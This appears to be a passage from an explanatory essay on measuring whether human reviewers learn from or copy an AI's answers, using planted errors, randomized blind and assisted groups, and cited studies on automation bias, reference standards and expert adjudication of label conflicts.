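| Blind votes | Most confirm after seeing the AI's answer | Still split after seeing it | Most reject after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confirm | Separate support for the finding, which the AI's answer hardly changed | The AI's wording or reasons raised doubts for some people | The AI's explanation exposed a problem with the answer |
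| Split | Learning or copying | A cause that the AI's answer didn't remove, such as ambiguity or different values | The details of the claim helped people to see that it was wrong |
| Most reject | Copying, unless the AI pointed to evidence that people had missed | Some people rely on the AI more than others | Separate evidence against the finding, and little sign of copying |

To tell whether reviewers are learning from the AI or copying it, a project needs findings it already knows to be true or false. If reviewers converge on true findings, the AI's answer has improved their verdicts, but copying a correct answer would have the same effect. If they also converge on planted false findings, they are probably deferring to the AI or being persuaded by its explanations. If they converge on the true findings but reject the planted ones, they are probably using the AI's answer to decide where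 to look and then checking for themselves.

Disagreement that persists after reviewers see the AI's answer suggests a difference that the answer can't resolve, such as where to draw the line between a harmless slip and a mistake. It can also hide many changed votes. If one reviewer switches to "confirm" out of trust in the AI and another switches to "reject" out of distrust, a three-to-two vote stays three to two. To detect this, the project has to keep each reviewer's votes from before and after seeing the answer.

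### Random groups and planted errors

A project can combine these checks in one experiment:

1. Have experts verify a set of true findings, and write false ones that resemble the AI's real mistakes.
2. Assign reviewers at random to a blind group or an assisted group, and give both groups the same items in random order.
3. Ask everyone for a vote and a short reason before anyone sees the AI's answer.
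4. Show the AI's answer to the assisted group. Ask the blind group to reconsider without it.
5. Compare the groups' final votes separately on true and false findings.
6. Repeat some items several weeks later to measure how consistent each reviewer is.

The blind group needs a second vote because people may correct themselves, or simply change their minds, when asked to look again. Random assignment spreads trusting and sceptical reviewers across the groups. Committing to a first answer may make people less willing to follow the AI, so a third group could see the AI's answer from the start, as reviewers would in ordinary work. A fourth could see only the AI's evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, showing the evidence alone was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right without lowering it when the verdict was wrong.

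Suppose the blind group confirms 70% of the true findings and 30% of the planted false ones, while the assisted group confirms 88% and 44%. If assisted reviewers copied the AI on a fifth of all findings, they would confirm 44% of the false ones (the fifth they copy, plus 30% of the rest) but only 76% of the true ones. The other 12 percentage points suggest that the AI also helped people recognise true findings. This calculation assumes that people copy equally often on true and false findings, which might not hold if the planted errors are unusually easy to spot.

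The comparison needs many votes on planted errors. With 100 votes in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 30% to 44% runs from about 1 to 27 percentage points. With 400 in each group, it runs from about 7 to 21. The true intervals would be wider because votes on the same finding are related. The project must also remove the planted errors before calculating the AI's precision. Adding 20 false findings to the running example's 100 would lower the apparent precision from 80% to 67%.

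Without planted errors, a trial may contain few wrong answers to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, adopting the wrong prediction made a pathologist less accurate. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is more useful for judging what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

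The same problem affects *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated tumour cell percentages before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. This corrected 29 assessments and made 38 wrong. The researchers report a rate of automation bias, or undue acceptance of the AI's advice, of about 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so there was no error to adopt.

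Planted errors can reveal much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A group that saw no suggestions would show how much of the difference came from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm.

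*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes that comparison in a study of court rulings against people who don't respond to a claim. It counts over-reliance only when an assisted reviewer follows a wrong recommendation on a question that unassisted reviewers get right. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from following correct recommendations outweighed the losses.

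A smaller gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong doesn't show that its assistance did harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly. The researchers interpret the difference as over-reliance. But a wrong answer gives people less to learn from, so some difference would be likely even if they checked everything carefully. It would be clearer evidence that wrong answers had misled people if they were less accurate than the unassisted group on the questions the AI got wrong.

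### A knee X-ray study with two answer keys

All these comparisons depend on knowing which answers are right. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much the choice of reference standard can matter. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI's help and once without, in random order, 28 days apart. Another 17 students enrolled but missed the second session.

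In the assisted session, students gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and a heatmap of the areas behind the prediction, and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the AI's predictions would match a public repository's labels on 35, miss eight cases and raise seven false alarms. Measured against those labels, the students were 60.4% accurate without the AI and 65.3% accurate with it.

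The researchers also asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images from 0 to 4 without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's predictions or one another's grades. The three then met to resolve their disagreements. They gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, which is too uncertain to count as either healthy or arthritic. The researchers left those images out of the main analysis against the panel's grades.

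| Result | Repository labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Change in the odds of a right answer | +23% (p = 0.002) | +16% (p = 0.178) |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected after seeing the AI's answer | 184 | 61 |
| Right diagnoses spoiled after seeing it | 59 | 40 |
| Final diagnoses that matched a wrong AI prediction | 15.6% | 7.8% |

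The higher accuracy against the panel's grades doesn't mean that the students were good at the task, because 21 of the 27 remaining images showed osteoarthritis and always answering "yes" would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and arthritic knees equal weight, rose from 76.4% to 81.0% with the AI. The statistical evidence for a gain was mixed, so a small benefit is possible. The main test was not significant, but a test on each student's overall accuracy was (p = 0.037), as was the comparison of diagnoses before and after the AI's prediction (p = 0.046).

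Most of the apparent benefit came from the images that the panel could not classify. Seeing the AI's prediction raised accuracy against the repository labels by 7.7 percentage points on those 23 images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. The AI had learned from the same repository's labels, so it may have taught students the repository's way of settling borderline cases rather than how to recognise arthritis. The AI made almost no difference when the researchers instead counted every grade 1 image as healthy, and it gave a small gain that was not significant when they counted them all as arthritic.

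The students' errors also looked different under each rule. With grade 1 images left out, every wrong AI prediction that students accepted was a missed case of arthritis, because the AI had made no false alarms on the remaining images. With grade 1 counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms. More extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the repository labels, but not when scored against the panel's grades.

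The panel's grades are also an uncertain standard. Its members' independent grades had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.181 on the five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes-or-no question, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. Their grades were also more severe, on average, than the repository's. Some images with the same three independent grades received different final grades after discussion. Baltay and colleagues accept that they can't tell which standard is closer to the truth, but they show that the conclusion about the AI depends on which one is used, at least with these students, these images and an AI they had chosen for its imperfections.

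The study has no control for the effect of a second look, because students working without the AI gave only one diagnosis. Random changes of mind are unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy measured against the repository labels. More than half of the first diagnoses were right, so random changes would have introduced more errors than they corrected. But some students may have corrected themselves after looking at the image again.

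### Experts as referees between an AI and existing labels

When an AI disagrees with existing human labels, a project can send just those conflicts to experts. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), using four public datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They combined the answers of four language models, each given four prompts, on 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers judged the conflicts without seeing the original labels or the models' answers.

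| Type of text | Examples where the AI disagreed with the original label | Examples where experts found the original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Going by the percentages, the experts sided with the AI in 84 of 182 conflicts, or 46%. When the AI was more than 95% confident, they sided with it more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared language models' ratings of summaries with crowd workers' ratings, using existing expert ratings to settle conflicts. A project with little expert time could therefore have its experts first review the conflicts where the AI is most confident.

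The experts often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.49 for their independent judgments, which rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each example, also separately, and agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.07. Nahum and colleagues chose workers with minimal qualifications and no special training, so the result doesn't apply to more carefully selected crowds.

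With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Part of this rise came from the method. The experts reviewed only examples where the combined AI's answer conflicted with the original label, so a correction could only turn that answer from wrong to right, and GPT-4 was one of the four models combined. Mistakes that the AI and the original labels shared remained in the corrected labels. Experts could estimate how common those mistakes are by checking a random sample of the examples on which the AI and the labels agreed.

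### One final answer or the whole vote

Once a project understands why its reviewers disagree, it can either adjudicate, meaning that someone reviews the dispute and chooses one answer, or keep the distribution of votes. Adjudication suits questions that evidence can settle, such as how many pairs a dataset holds. The adjudicator can check the dataset's documentation, and one person who has found the relevant page should outweigh four who haven't. A project also needs a single answer when it has to act, as when a journal must decide whether to publish a correction.

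An adjudicator can also impose a personal threshold. In *BAIT*, a third annotator, the first author, reviewed every label. Labels that either of the first two annotators had given with high confidence stayed, and the third annotator decided the less certain disputes. The final set has 23 articles with negativity bias, close to the lenient annotator's 24 and about twice the strict annotator's 11. The final labels alone don't show that a trained annotator found the bias in less than half of those articles.

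Supporters of keeping the full distribution of labels argue that many disagreements aren't mistakes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors. For questions like these, a majority label would discard information about what people think.

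A distribution of answers also allows a finer test of an AI than a majority label does. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that compare the distribution an AI predicts with the distribution of people's answers. One measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. If 60% of people call a post offensive, an AI that predicts 80% has a distance of 0.4 (0.2 for "offensive" and 0.2 for "not offensive"), while one that predicts 100% has a distance of 0.8. Scoring against the majority label would count both as correct.

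Keeping every vote means including careless ones, so the checks for consistency and expertise still matter. Small panels give only a rough estimate of opinion. If three of five reviewers call a post offensive, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would agree runs from about 23% to 88%.

| Question | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Does the dataset hold 30 million pairs? | Adjudicate, using the documentation |
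| Is this step in the proof wrong? | Adjudicate, using someone with the expertise |
| Does this scan show disease? | Adjudicate with further tests where possible, and allow "indeterminate" as an answer |
| Is this post offensive? | Keep the distribution, and report groups separately if they differ |
| Is this post misleading? | Adjudicate its factual claims, and keep the distribution for the impression it leaves |
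| How serious is this bug? | Keep the distribution of scores, and adjudicate if the team must decide whether to fix it |

A project that adjudicates can still store the original votes, along with each reviewer's reasons and whether they had seen the AI's answer. If its experts later change their minds about what counts as a mistake, it can recalculate its results without asking everyone to vote again.
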